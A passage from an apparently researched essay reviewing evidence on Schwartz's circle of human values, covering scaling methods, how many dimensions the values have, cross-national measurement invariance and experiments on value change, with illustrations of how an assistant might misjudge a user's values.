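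Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's...*, ran the same kind of analysis on 3,272 residents of Mannheim, Germany. They report that 97 percent of respondents had a misfit within two standard deviations of the average. This shows there were few outliers, but it is weak evidence that the circle describes most people well, because about 95 percent of cases fall within two standard deviations in many ordinary distributions. One of the outliers rated conformity as important on one questionnaire and unimportant on the other.

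These studies use a single set of ratings from each person. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states in real-time behaviors*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) instead asked 374 participants, seven times a day for a week, what they had just been doing and which values had been important to them while they did it. Participants answered on their phones, providing data on 13,873 acts. The values formed the circle when people had acted by choice but not when they hadn't, which makes sense if the circle comes from trade-offs that people make when they are free to choose.

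Values also ranked quite differently by their importance in the moment than by how much people endorsed them in general. *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) gives the example of prayer. People who value tradition pray more often than others, while people who value caring for those close to them do not. But caring becomes more important to people while they are praying than at other times, perhaps because they are praying for their families. An assistant that noticed a user's concern for family during religious occasions could therefore correctly identify what matters to the user on those occasions but wrongly conclude that the user values family more than other people do.

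In *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) examined how general values and momentary values each vary between people and within a person, which gives four structures. All four were stable over time and matched Schwartz's circle only in part. They consider the variation of momentary values within a person the most accurate test of Schwartz's theory. Predicting how one user of an assistant differs from another requires the structure between people, which most studies measure.

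### Whether the method favors circles

For years, the evidence for the circle came from maps on which researchers drew boundaries between groups of points and judged whether the order was right. In *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, Schwartz and Boehnke acknowledged that support from more than 60 countries had come from such "subjective judgments of visual plots". They formally tested a structure specified in advance, which they described as the first statistical test of the theory. The structure fits some countries better than others.

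A more basic problem is that ordinal scaling ignores the size of the correlations. If the formula in the worked example were r = 0.1 + 0.04 · cos(angle), neighbors would correlate at 0.13 and opposites at 0.06. The order of the correlations would be unchanged, so the map would be the same perfect circle with a stress of 0. But the circle's two components would capture 21 percent of the variance, barely more than the 20 percent that any two of ten unrelated ratings account for. A good map can therefore show that the values come in the predicted order without showing how much of the difference between people depends on that order.

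These maps depend only on the order of the correlations, so they don't show the general level, because adding a constant to every correlation leaves that order unchanged. This is why Borg and colleagues found almost the same map with centered and uncentered ratings. A two-dimensional map is therefore not evidence that people differ in only two ways.

Unfolding can even produce a circle that doesn't reflect people's answers. The method works on distances, so researchers subtract each rating from a constant, which turns high ratings into short distances. On a six-point scale the natural constant is 6, and the distances run from 0 to 5. If a researcher used 1,000 instead, the distances would run from 994 to 999, and everyone would be about equally far from every value. The best map would then put all the people close together in the center and the values in a ring around them, and it would fit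 almost perfectly whatever the answers were. Borg and Bardi point out that centered ratings have no natural constant, and they recommend raw ratings partly for that reason.

The circle in the Mannheim data does not seem to be an artifact of this kind. Borg and colleagues got the same map when the program started from random positions as when it started from an ideal circle. They also put 22 scores from two separately developed questionnaires on one map, and values with the same name were mostly close together. Forcing the points onto a perfect circle raised the stress from 0.09 to 0.14.

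The circular order is probably real, but it could come partly from the meanings of the words. When people sort values into piles by similarity, without rating how much they care about each one, roughly the same order appears. Someone who considers "obedience" and "respect for tradition" similar ideas may rate them similarly for that reason alone. The evidence from freely chosen acts is harder to explain this way, because the same words did not form a circle when people had no choice about how to act.

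### Two to five dimensions from one sample

The German sociologist Helmut Klages and his coworkers started with two dimensions, one for duty, acceptance and security and the other for self-actualization and social engagement. They later settled on three: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism. This scheme puts self-direction under creativity and stimulation under hedonism, so it has no counterpart to Schwartz's openness to change.

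The Mannheim survey included Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire and one derived from Klages's work, so Borg and colleagues could apply each method to each questionnaire. When they extracted three components from Schwartz's portraits, they got Klages's three dimensions. The standard rules for choosing the number of components gave four or five. With four, the hedonism and materialism component broke up, and the result matched Schwartz's four higher-order values. Multidimensional scaling fitted the ten values from the same portraits onto a circle in two dimensions, with a stress of 0.029.

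Klages's three dimensions did not emerge so clearly from the questionnaire based on his own theory. The rules again indicated at least four or five components, and the items about religion always formed a separate component. Scaling also placed the values from this questionnaire in a circle.

The methods give different counts of dimensions because they represent the ratings differently. Component analysis describes the ratings with a set of axes, which researchers usually rotate until each one runs through a cluster of related items. Items spread evenly around a circle have no natural clusters, so the number and position of the axes depend on which items the questionnaire includes and when the researcher stops adding axes. Scaling produces a simple map of which values are similar, and that map can stay a circle as values are added. When Borg and colleagues added peace of mind, for example,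 it fitted between existing values without changing the structure.

They also object to calling the circle's two contrasts dimensions at all. In their view, the values form a single scale whose ends join, like a color wheel. One number, an angle, gives a value's position on the circle. Locating a person inside the circle takes two numbers, or three if the person's average rating counts. All three counts are compatible with the same data, and "two-dimensional" is correct only for the differences between people after centering.

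Religion was the clearest exception to the circle. It sat near tradition, conformity and security on the map, which made sense, but it contributed by far the most to the stress. Borg and colleagues concluded that for most people religion is partly unrelated to the other values. This limits what an assistant can infer from a user's religious holidays, because some of the user's devotion may be unrelated to how much they value novelty, ambition or anything else on the circle.

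Klages and his coworkers also found many people, often the largest group in their surveys, who valued both duty and creativity highly. They called these people active realists and thought them especially capable. A critic replied that a competent citizen ought to have clear priorities among conflicting values. In Schwartz's model, active realists have a high average rating and no strong preference for either side of the circle. As with average ratings in general, it is unresolved whether they are committed to many things or just agree with many statements.

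### Counts from other inventories

Other questionnaires give still more answers, though many of them ask about different things.

| Inventory or theory | Whom or what it compares | Groups or dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's survey | Individuals | 36 values, with no agreed set of factors |
| Schwartz's refined theory | Individuals | 19 values, usually mapped in two dimensions |
| Gouveia's functional theory | Individuals | 6 groups of values |
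| Moral foundations questionnaires | Individuals | 2, 5 or 6 |
| Inglehart's materialism scale | Societies and individuals | 1 |
| Inglehart–Welzel map | Countries | 2 |
| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | Countries | 6, originally 4 |

Researchers tried in 1975 and again in 1995 to reduce Rokeach's 36 values to a few underlying factors, without consistent success. One reason may be that his survey asks people to rank the values in two lists of 18. Everyone's ranks on a list add up to the same total, so the values on that list must be slightly negatively correlated on average, much as they are after centering. Schwartz and Bilsky did find structure in the same 36 values by looking for regions on a map instead of factors. They identified seven or eight types of value, arranged in two dimensions.

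The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used a single dimension from materialism (a concern with physical and economic security) to postmaterialism (a concern with freedom and self-expression). His later map with Christian Welzel places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Hofstede, whose research began with IBM employees, proposed dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism and argued that they apply only to differences between countries. Other researchers have since measured them in individuals.

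Comparing countries can produce a different number of value dimensions from comparing people, even with the same questions. Suppose that rising incomes make a society both more tolerant and less religious. Country averages would then fall along one line, so tolerance and religiousness would look like a single dimension. Within each country, a person's tolerance might still be unrelated to how religious they are. In that case, an assistant that learned the pattern from country averages would misjudge individual users.

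The moral foundations questionnaires cover only moral concerns, so they don't measure how people differ in their desire for pleasure or excitement. The original version measured five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers often combine the first two into one dimension and the last three into another. In 2023, the psychologist Mohammad Atari and coworkers introduced a revised version that divides fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions), for a total of six foundations.

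A low count may therefore just mean that a questionnaire leaves a lot out. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, note that Inglehart's dimension misses benevolence and power. A high count can result from splitting the same range into more categories. Hanel and colleagues explain that values form a continuum, which researchers can divide into few or many categories, as they can the color spectrum. When Schwartz went from 10 values to 19, he divided the same circle more finely rather than adding nine dimensions.

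Hanel and colleagues gave questionnaires for seven models of values to 271 university students to see which best predicted prosocial behavior, mental health and environmental behavior. Four of the questionnaires, including Rokeach's and Inglehart's, were too unreliable to use. Of the remaining three, Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire best predicted all three outcomes. This result favors Schwartz's measure, but the study provides little evidence about the theories behind the four excluded questionnaires.

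An earlier comparison they describe had a different result. Inglehart's measure was less internally consistent than Schwartz's ten values, but it more consistently predicted people's openness to immigration, church attendance and satisfaction with life. A coarse measure can predict better than a finer one if its single dimension happens to match what is being predicted.

### Whether narrow values predict more than broad ones

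If a few broad dimensions predict behavior as well as 19 separate values do, an assistant could ignore the differences that the circle leaves out. Those differences are partly measurement noise, and only the part that isn't noise could help predict behavior.

Skimina tested this by comparing broad and narrow measures of values and personality traits in 767 people who reported how often they had done 209 everyday activities. Broad and narrow measures predicted narrow groups of activities about equally well, and the broad measures predicted broad groups better. The first result goes against a common rule in psychology that a predictor should be as broad as what it predicts. In her second study, which recorded behavior as it happened, the contrast between openness to change and conservation predicted more than the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, though the effects were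 small.

These averages can hide cases where a narrow value matters a great deal. In the earlier study of attitudes to immigration, only the societal part of security predicted a belief that immigration does harm. A single score for security would have combined its two parts, and a score for conservation would have added tradition and conformity.

The narrow values do at least seem to be distinct. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) asked 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States about their values, their own behavior and their partner's behavior. A factor analysis supported separating all 19 values, as well as 19 matching kinds of behavior. Skimina's results show, however, that distinct values don't guarantee better predictions. An assistant could reasonably start with the broad dimensions to predict a user's general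 habits, but a question about one charity or job may depend on a narrow value that the assistant has to learn separately.

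## Whether the structure is the same across groups

Suppose a developer uses surveys from Germany to estimate how tradition relates to ambition, but the user with the job offer lives in Ghana. The estimate could be wrong because the questionnaire doesn't measure tradition the same way in Ghana, or because the two values are actually related differently there. Psychologists have standard tests for the measurement problem. They have paid less attention to whether the relations between values differ between countries, though this matters at least as much for the assistant.

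### Three levels of comparability

Tests of measurement invariance start from the factor model, with one more term:

answer to an item = intercept + loading × value + error.

The new term is the intercept, the answer the model predicts for someone whose value is zero, so a portrait that is easy to agree with has a high intercept. The error is the remainder from the earlier version. Researchers fit the model to all the groups at once, then refit it in steps, each requiring more of its numbers to be equal across groups. If the fit gets much worse at some step, the groups probably differ in the numbers that step made equal.

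| Level | What has to be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | The overall pattern |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values relate to each other and to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Unequal loadings can make a trade-off look weaker than it is. Suppose tradition correlates with stimulation at −0.50 in each of two countries, and a researcher measures stimulation perfectly but tradition with a single portrait. In both countries, tradition has a variance of 1 and the portrait's measurement error has a variance of 0.36. If the portrait's loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in the other, its correlations with stimulation will be −0.40 and −0.28.

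Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, explain that metric invariance (equal loadings across groups) is enough for comparing covariances and unstandardized regression slopes. It doesn't make every correlation comparable, because correlations also depend on how much people in each group vary, and correlations between questionnaire scores depend on the amount of measurement error too.

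Unequal intercepts create false differences between averages. Suppose three portraits measure tradition in countries A and B, each with a loading of 0.8, and people in both countries have an average tradition of 3. The intercepts are all 1.0, except that in B a translator has turned "follow the customs" into "respect the customs". More people agree with that, so its intercept is 1.9. The average answers are then:

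| | Portrait 1 | Portrait 2 | Portrait 3 | Tradition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Country B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

If an odd translation raises everyone's answer to one tradition portrait by the same amount in country B, that country can seem 0.3 more traditional than country A, even though people in both value tradition equally. Correlations within each country stay the same, because adding a constant to everyone's answer doesn't change how people differ. Centering, which subtracts each person's overall average from their scores, would remove a national habit of agreeing with everything. It hardly helps here, because one odd translation raises that average by only 0.016 in a questionnaire with 57 portraits.

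### What the questionnaires achieve

*Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) tested the 21-portrait questionnaire on 39,596 people in 20 countries, using the first round of the European Social Survey. Configural invariance requires the correlation between any two factors to be below 1, since otherwise they are the same factor. The questionnaire could distinguish only seven values this way, so researchers had to merge some neighbors among the original ten. Those seven had metric invariance, which supports comparing how values relate to attitudes across the countries. Scalar invariance held only within subsets of the countries, so the survey does not support ranking all 20 by how much their people value tradition.

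Some of the differences may come from how people took the survey. Most respondents filled in the questionnaire with an interviewer present, but almost everyone in Finland and Sweden returned it by post, and people may describe themselves differently when no interviewer is there.

The questionnaire's short length is also a problem. Some methodologists accept partial invariance, which requires only two portraits per value to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. When a value has only two portraits, both must meet this requirement. A 40-portrait version did better in a comparison of Poland and Germany, where every value except stimulation reached scalar invariance.

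The 57-portrait questionnaire improved on both. *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (Cieciuch, Davidov, Vecchione and colleagues, 2014) tested it in eight countries: Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Metric invariance held for all 19 values in almost all countries, and scalar invariance held for 10 of the values. The test left out nine portraits that had measured their values poorly in earlier research, and the 3,011 participants were volunteers, mostly women.

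But exact equality may be too strict a requirement. Cieciuch and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers with a Bayesian method that lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between countries, as long as the differences average zero. In simulations, differences with a variance of 0.01 or 0.05 did not distort the conclusions. With a variance of 0.01, about 95 percent of the differences are smaller than 0.2. All 19 values passed this test. The two results are compatible because the intercepts of nine values could differ by amounts too small to matter.

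Some comparisons fail even the looser standard. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov, Algesheimer and Schmidt, 2018) applied it to 274,447 respondents from the 15 countries that took part in all of the European survey's first six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round. Conservation, which the assistant needs for tradition, and self-transcendence, which it needs for helping strangers, passed in only some of the countries.

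Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) ran the broadest test so far, on 49 cultural groups from every inhabited continent. They tested for exact invariance and judged each step mainly by the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should fall by no more than about 0.01. Making the loadings equal across groups lowered the index by 0.006 for self-transcendence, 0.007 for conservation and 0.011 for openness to change, and they accepted metric invariance for all three. Making the intercepts equal lowered it by 0.07 to 0.12, so scalar invariance failed for all four higher-order values.

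Self-enhancement was the exception at the metric level, because its model fitted too poorly even before any loadings had to be equal. It came close to metric invariance after Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed for two pairs of portraits with very similar meanings, such as having ambitions and being successful. The fit was worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and was generally worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity make fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest, such as achievement and wealth.

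Schwartz and Cieciuch consider metric invariance enough for comparing how different groups rank the values. This standard seems too weak, because a mistranslation like the one in country B would still raise a value's score by 0.28 after centering. In their data, that is enough to lift a value from the median score for face to above achievement, hedonism and both kinds of security.

They also tested each higher-order value in a separate model, because opposed values would otherwise have complicated the analysis. So the invariance results don't show whether the trade-off between tradition and achievement is equally strong everywhere. Their best evidence on that question is their map of the 19 values. They rotated each group's map to match the average map as closely as possible and then compared the coordinates, counting a similarity above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on one dimension,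 and 40 matched on the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second.

Similar differences can exist within a single country. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57 portraits to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. Scalar invariance held between men and women, so their average scores are comparable. Only metric invariance held across age groups, and self-enhancement slightly exceeded the usual limit even for that. A Chinese teenager and a 60-year-old could therefore get different scores for tradition even if they value it equally.

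The Chinese map mostly followed the theory, but some values were out of place. Dependability, which Schwartz counts as part of benevolence, lay between self-enhancement and conservation, opposite caring. Personal and societal security lay close to universalism. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see trustworthiness as a condition of success, and their own safety as part of everyone's. The three dependability portraits had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.55, so measurement error could explain the value's position. But dependability was in the same place in the Chinese sample of the 49-group study, which makes that explanation less likely.

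The map for people aged 51 to 60 differed greatly from the overall one, with similarities of 0.78 and 0.48. Wang and colleagues mention the Cultural Revolution as a possible reason, but this age group had only 91 people. Earlier research in China shows why sample size matters, since five of six samples from a meta-analysis fitted the circle poorly, while a later sample of 10,652 students fitted it.

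### Whether the trade-offs are constant

That meta-analysis is the largest direct test of the circle. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten original values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations and fitted a quasi-circumplex model to each. In three clusters, which included nearly half of the people, the model fitted well statistically and the order of the values closely matched the theory. The model clearly failed in two clusters. Results for the other three were mixed; in one of these, the model fitted statistically but placed all ten values in one half of the circle.

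In both of the clusters that failed, the values formed just two groups, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. One of these clusters consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. But other Eastern European samples were in a cluster where the order of the values was nearly right, so region alone does not explain the failure. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute the differences to combinations of culture, questionnaire and type of sample. They had to assume measurement invariance because they had only correlations between scores, not individual answers.

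Later work explains the two-group pattern by dividing the circle along its diagonals. One diagonal contrasts a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) with a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement). The other contrasts growth (openness to change and self-transcendence) with protection (conservation and self-enhancement). If S is a person's position on the social–personal axis and G their position on the growth–protection axis, then, ignoring error:

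- self-transcendence = S + G
- conservation = S − G
- openness to change = −S + G
- self-enhancement = −S − G

Suppose S and G are unrelated and have variances s and g. The correlation between conservation and self-transcendence is then

(s − g) / (s + g).

If s and g are equal, this correlation is 0 and the values form a circle. As g shrinks, the circle flattens into an ellipse and the correlation rises toward 1. The correlation between openness and self-transcendence is the negative of this one, so it falls toward −1. Opposite values such as openness and conservation correlate at −1 throughout.

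Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how much of the variance in answers the growth–protection axis accounted for in 98 national samples from the European Social Survey. The share was 22 percent in Austria in 2002 but only 2 percent in Turkey in 2008. It was below 5 percent in nine samples, all from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The share correlated at 0.76 with an index of economic and social development.

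In Slovakia in 2008, the social–personal axis accounted for 29 percent of the variance and the growth–protection axis for less than 5 percent. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation above 0.71 between conservation and self-transcendence. If the user lived there, their regard for tradition would be evidence that they also care about helping strangers, but it wouldn't be in a country where the two axes have equal variances.

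A general habit of agreeing might explain part of this. In the same analysis, a tendency to rate everything high or low accounted for 12 to 32 percent of the variance. Samples where this tendency was larger tended to have less variance on the growth–protection axis (a correlation of −0.71), but it was almost unrelated to the variance on the social–personal axis. If careless agreement were hiding the structure of people's values, it should have weakened both axes.

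Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, extended the comparison to 376 samples from 104 countries, with 466,047 people and three questionnaires. They centered the ratings and calculated the correlations within each sample.

| Higher-order values | Average correlation | Range across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation (opposite) | −0.73 | −0.86 to −0.45 |
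| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement (opposite) | −0.56 | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 for these two pairs together |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | −0.41 | |
| Openness and self-enhancement | 0.09 | −0.36 to 0.60 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | 0.08 | −0.45 to 0.55 |

Opposite values correlated negatively in every sample, but the correlations between some neighboring values were positive in some samples and negative in others. For example, Rudnev (2018) notes in *Relations between values vary with economic development* that openness and self-enhancement correlate negatively in France and strongly positively in Slovakia.

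Negative correlations arise partly from centering, which would make the correlations among four equally variable scores average about −0.33; the six averages in the table have a mean of −0.32. Without centering, almost all the correlations were positive, but their order and the effect of national income on the correlations between neighbors were similar. The differences between pairs and between countries are therefore more informative than a correlation's sign.

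The correlations between neighboring values were weaker in richer countries, and national income explained up to 40 percent of the differences between countries. After controlling for income, Rudnev and colleagues unexpectedly found stronger correlations in countries with more average years of schooling. They conclude that values tend to vary along one dimension in poorer countries and along two in richer ones.

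Their explanation is that people who have met their basic needs can pursue a wider range of goals. An earlier study that sorted Europeans into five types is consistent with this explanation. About 20 percent belonged to a type that rated both openness and self-transcendence highly. This type was more common in richer countries, and in some poorer countries no respondents belonged to it.

Rudnev and colleagues argue that these differences in how values relate are real rather than measurement errors, because the same bias is unlikely to appear in three different questionnaires. This is a good argument that faulty translations and badly worded items don't explain the differences, but it is weaker against response habits, which could affect any questionnaire that asks for ratings.

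Such differences can also change what a value predicts. An earlier study found that self-transcendence predicted favorable attitudes to immigrants more strongly in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that, in poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence tend to score low on openness, which makes their attitudes less favorable.

Politics can have a similar effect. Davidov and colleagues describe research on the Israeli election of 1988, when religious practice was a central issue and the contrast between tradition and self-direction best separated the parties' supporters. In Italy in 2001, the contrast was between security and power on the right and universalism and benevolence on the left. An assistant that had learned how values relate to votes in one of these elections would have used the wrong values to predict votes in the other.

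### Whether the measurement problem is overstated

Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that psychologists worry too much about invariance, because tests of it often fail for arithmetical reasons. On a scale from 1 to 6, the variance of a group's answers can't exceed (m − 1)(6 − m), where m is the group's average. The limit is 6.25 for an average of 3.5 but only 0.96 for an average of 5.8. If nearly everyone in a country agrees with a portrait, their answers can't vary much, and the relation of those answers to others may weaken even if people there understand the portrait as people elsewhere do. So a failed test doesn't show that cultures understand the items differently. Welzel and his coauthors add that such failures don't affect how the measured values relate to other variables.

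They also reject the factor model for this purpose, because it requires the answers to be correlated. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, illustrates the alternative with a survey that adds up how much beer, wine and spirits a person drinks. The total is meaningful even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. Welzel and his coauthors think that country scores for values can work the same way, and that averaging over many people removes most of the error.

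Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that the critics give too little theoretical reason to treat values like totals. They also object to using a score's relation to other variables to prove it is valid, because comparing those relations across countries already assumes the scores are comparable. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answer in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

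*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), by Kusano and coworkers, traces invariance standards to concerns about fairness in high-stakes testing of individuals and argues that these standards rarely suit comparisons of cultures. It proposes checking scores against outside measures instead. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, simulated this check with shifted intercepts. The shifts could weaken, hide or inflate a true correlation across countries, depending on whether the bias ran with or against the real differences. A strong correlation with an outside measure therefore does not prove that the scores are comparable.

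Bratt compared simple averages with scores that allowed for non-invariance, using data on trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries. At the country level, the two were practically indistinguishable, although simple averages can make results look more certain than they are. This finding about trust may not carry over to values.

Bratt also shows that passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee comparability. In the numerical example, if all three intercepts were 0.8 higher in country B than in A, the answers would be exactly the same as if people in B valued tradition one unit more, because the loadings are 0.8. A test based only on these answers can detect a shift in one portrait's intercept, but not an equal shift in all three.

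The critics are right that a failed test is weak evidence of a difference in meaning, but the failure may still be a problem. Averaging cancels errors that differ randomly from person to person, but everyone in country B reads the same mistranslated portrait, so a larger sample doesn't remove its effect. An assistant that serves one user also can't rely on a country average.

### What each kind of transfer requires

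An assistant that infers one value from another could use a formula such as

predicted ambition = average ambition + slope × (user's tradition − average tradition).

To take the slope from another country, the developer needs metric invariance and a trade-off that is the same in both countries. Scalar invariance is unnecessary if the averages come from the user's own country, because a mistranslated portrait raises the user's score and the national average equally. The developer does need it when pooling countries and using one average for everyone, because the false 0.3 then becomes part of the user's tradition score.

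By this standard, the assistant's guess about novelty is the safest, because openness and conservation were opposed in every sample. A guess about the foreign charity is much riskier, because the correlation between conservation and self-transcendence ranged from −0.45 to 0.55 across samples. The assistant should base that guess on data from people in the user's country, or ask the user instead.

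An experiment that tries to change a value needs scalar invariance between the measurements taken before and after it. Researchers subtract each person's first score from the second, and the intercepts cancel only if they stayed the same. An essay in praise of tradition could change the intercepts by leading people to count family dinners as "customs", which would raise their scores even if they cared no more about tradition than before. Comparing the size of the effect in two countries also requires metric invariance between the countries.

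Training a model on one value domain and testing it on another requires no invariance across groups if all the judgments come from one group. If they come from several, the domains need at least configural invariance, so that the same examples belong to the same domain in every group. This could fail for dependability in China. A model trained on Chinese judgments about benevolence might also learn about achievement, and a developer could then mistake its success on achievement dilemmas for transfer. Comparing how strongly a model favors tradition after training on different countries' judgments would require scalar invariance, which even the value questionnaires have rarely achieved.

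## Whether changing one value changes others in people

To find out whether someone who comes to care more about tradition will care less about novelty, researchers have to change a value deliberately or measure the same people more than once, because correlations across people can't show how one person's values change together.

### Correlation and conflict

Suppose a surgeon rates achievement and benevolence equally highly. For years she has not had to choose between them, because operating well serves both. Then one evening she has only one free hour, and she must either work on a grant application due at midnight or visit a friend in the hospital. The two values now conflict, and her equal ratings don't predict which she will choose.

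A conflict like this can exist whatever the correlation between the two values across people. Suppose three of her colleagues rate them at 6 and 6, 4 and 4, and 2 and 2. The correlation is 1, but each colleague still has less time for friends when they work more. Conversely, if one town's schools praise ambition and another's praise kindness, the two values may correlate negatively across the towns even if nobody in either has ever had to choose between them.

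Choosing one value over another doesn't necessarily change how much a person cares about either. The surgeon may visit her friend and still value achievement as much as before. But *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) argues that values do change when the same conflict recurs. The paper's example is an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction. An employee who has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn every time, and will probably end up caring less about one of them.

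If this is right, a rise in one value should lower the values opposite it on the circle and raise its neighbors. Values a quarter of the way around should stay about the same.

### An experiment with false feedback

In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested this prediction on 175 students at Cardiff University. The students first ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's higher-order values. Those in the four experimental groups then saw an invented ranking that they believed was the average for Cardiff students. It put the four values from one higher-order value at the top.

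The students compared this ranking with their own and read a description of people with such priorities. In the self-transcendence group, the description mentioned concern for "the welfare of all human beings". The students then wrote their own explanation of why other students ranked the four values so highly. A control group memorized terms from a passage about memory instead.

Finally, everyone ranked 16 values that the feedback hadn't mentioned, so the experiment measured only effects that spread to other values. For example, students who had read that their peers prized loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace then ranked values such as forgiveness, honesty, social justice and broad-mindedness. The table shows how far each group of values moved in the average ranking. Positive numbers mean a rise in importance.

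| Values promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In all four experimental groups, the promoted values rose by more than two places and the opposing values fell by about two. None of the changes in unrelated values differed significantly from those in the control group.

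In a ranking, one value can move up only if another moves down. When self-transcendence rose by 2.34 places, the other three groups of values had to fall by about 2.34 places in total, or 0.78 each if split evenly. Instead, self-enhancement, the opposing group, fell by 2.60, and the two unrelated groups together rose slightly. The ranking format doesn't explain why the opposing values fell rather than the unrelated ones. Neither does the false feedback, which gave opposing values an average rank of 10.5 and unrelated values an average of 10 or 11.

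The format could still be the only reason students lowered any value. With ratings, a student could have raised forgiveness without lowering wealth. The experiment therefore shows which values people lower when they have to lower something, but not whether they would have lowered any otherwise.

In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked people to rate their past, present and future values. In the first of four studies, 62 students rated two opposing values, self-transcendence and self-enhancement. On average, they thought that both had become more important to them and would become more important still. Two further student samples gave similar answers, and centering the ratings did not reveal the expected trade-offs between the values. Some older participants seemed to recognize these trade-offs, but only in the fourth study, which covered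 adults up to age 65. People's beliefs about how their values change may be wrong, but these results suggest that young people can expect to care more about both of two opposing values when nothing forces them to choose.

Another worry is that the students may have worked out what the feedback implied. A student wanting to resemble peers who care about all human beings could guess that such people rank forgiveness high and wealth low. Maio and colleagues interviewed the students afterward and excluded nine who suspected the study was about value change. Most of the others were puzzled by that idea, because the second list contained different values. This makes deliberate compliance less likely, but the students could still have used their knowledge of which values go together without suspecting the study's purpose.

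### Priming and behavior

The paper's other four experiments used priming, which brings an idea to mind without arguing for it. Students unscrambled sentences or memorized lists containing words for a value, while a control group worked with neutral words such as "drawer". The researchers then measured behavior instead of rankings.

In the fifth experiment, 107 students searched for words in a puzzle and then heard a request to volunteer for unpaid research. Students who had seen words about achievement found more words in the puzzle than the control group and volunteered less time. Words about benevolence increased volunteering and lowered puzzle scores, although the drop in scores was only marginally significant. This design avoids the problem with rankings because the puzzle was over when the request came and a student could do well at both.

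The results for the other pair of higher-order values were weaker. In one experiment, students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and those who had read words about security cleaned up sooner than those who had read words about self-direction. In another, the security group asked for fewer answers to quiz questions they had been unable to answer than the self-direction group did. But in both experiments, which had about 20 students per group, the control group fell in between, and neither primed group differed significantly from it in a two-sided test. In the remaining experiment, with 116 students, words about tradition made students more modest about their faults and words about stimulation made them less so. Neither set of words affected how students rated their good qualities.

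Several well-known results in the wider field of priming research have failed to replicate. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37), which remained stable after adjusting for publication bias. With an effect of that size, the average primed participant scores higher than about 64 percent of the control group. The paper also summarizes earlier meta-analyses, including one on reminders of money that found a significant effect in published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones, whose researchers had committed to a plan in advance.

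The average of 0.37 covers primes as different as politeness, religion and money, so it doesn't measure how strongly priming a value suppresses behavior that serves its opposite. The fifth experiment still looks unusual, because each prime raised the matching behavior by about 0.9 standard deviations or more, over twice the average. Effects that large in a sample of 107 may well shrink in a larger one.

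Even if the effects are real, they may not be changes in values. Bringing achievement to mind can affect what a student does in the next ten minutes without changing how much the student cares about achievement. Similarly, a user's choice in a conversation with an assistant could depend on what they just discussed, even if the user's values stay the same.

### Changes outside the laboratory

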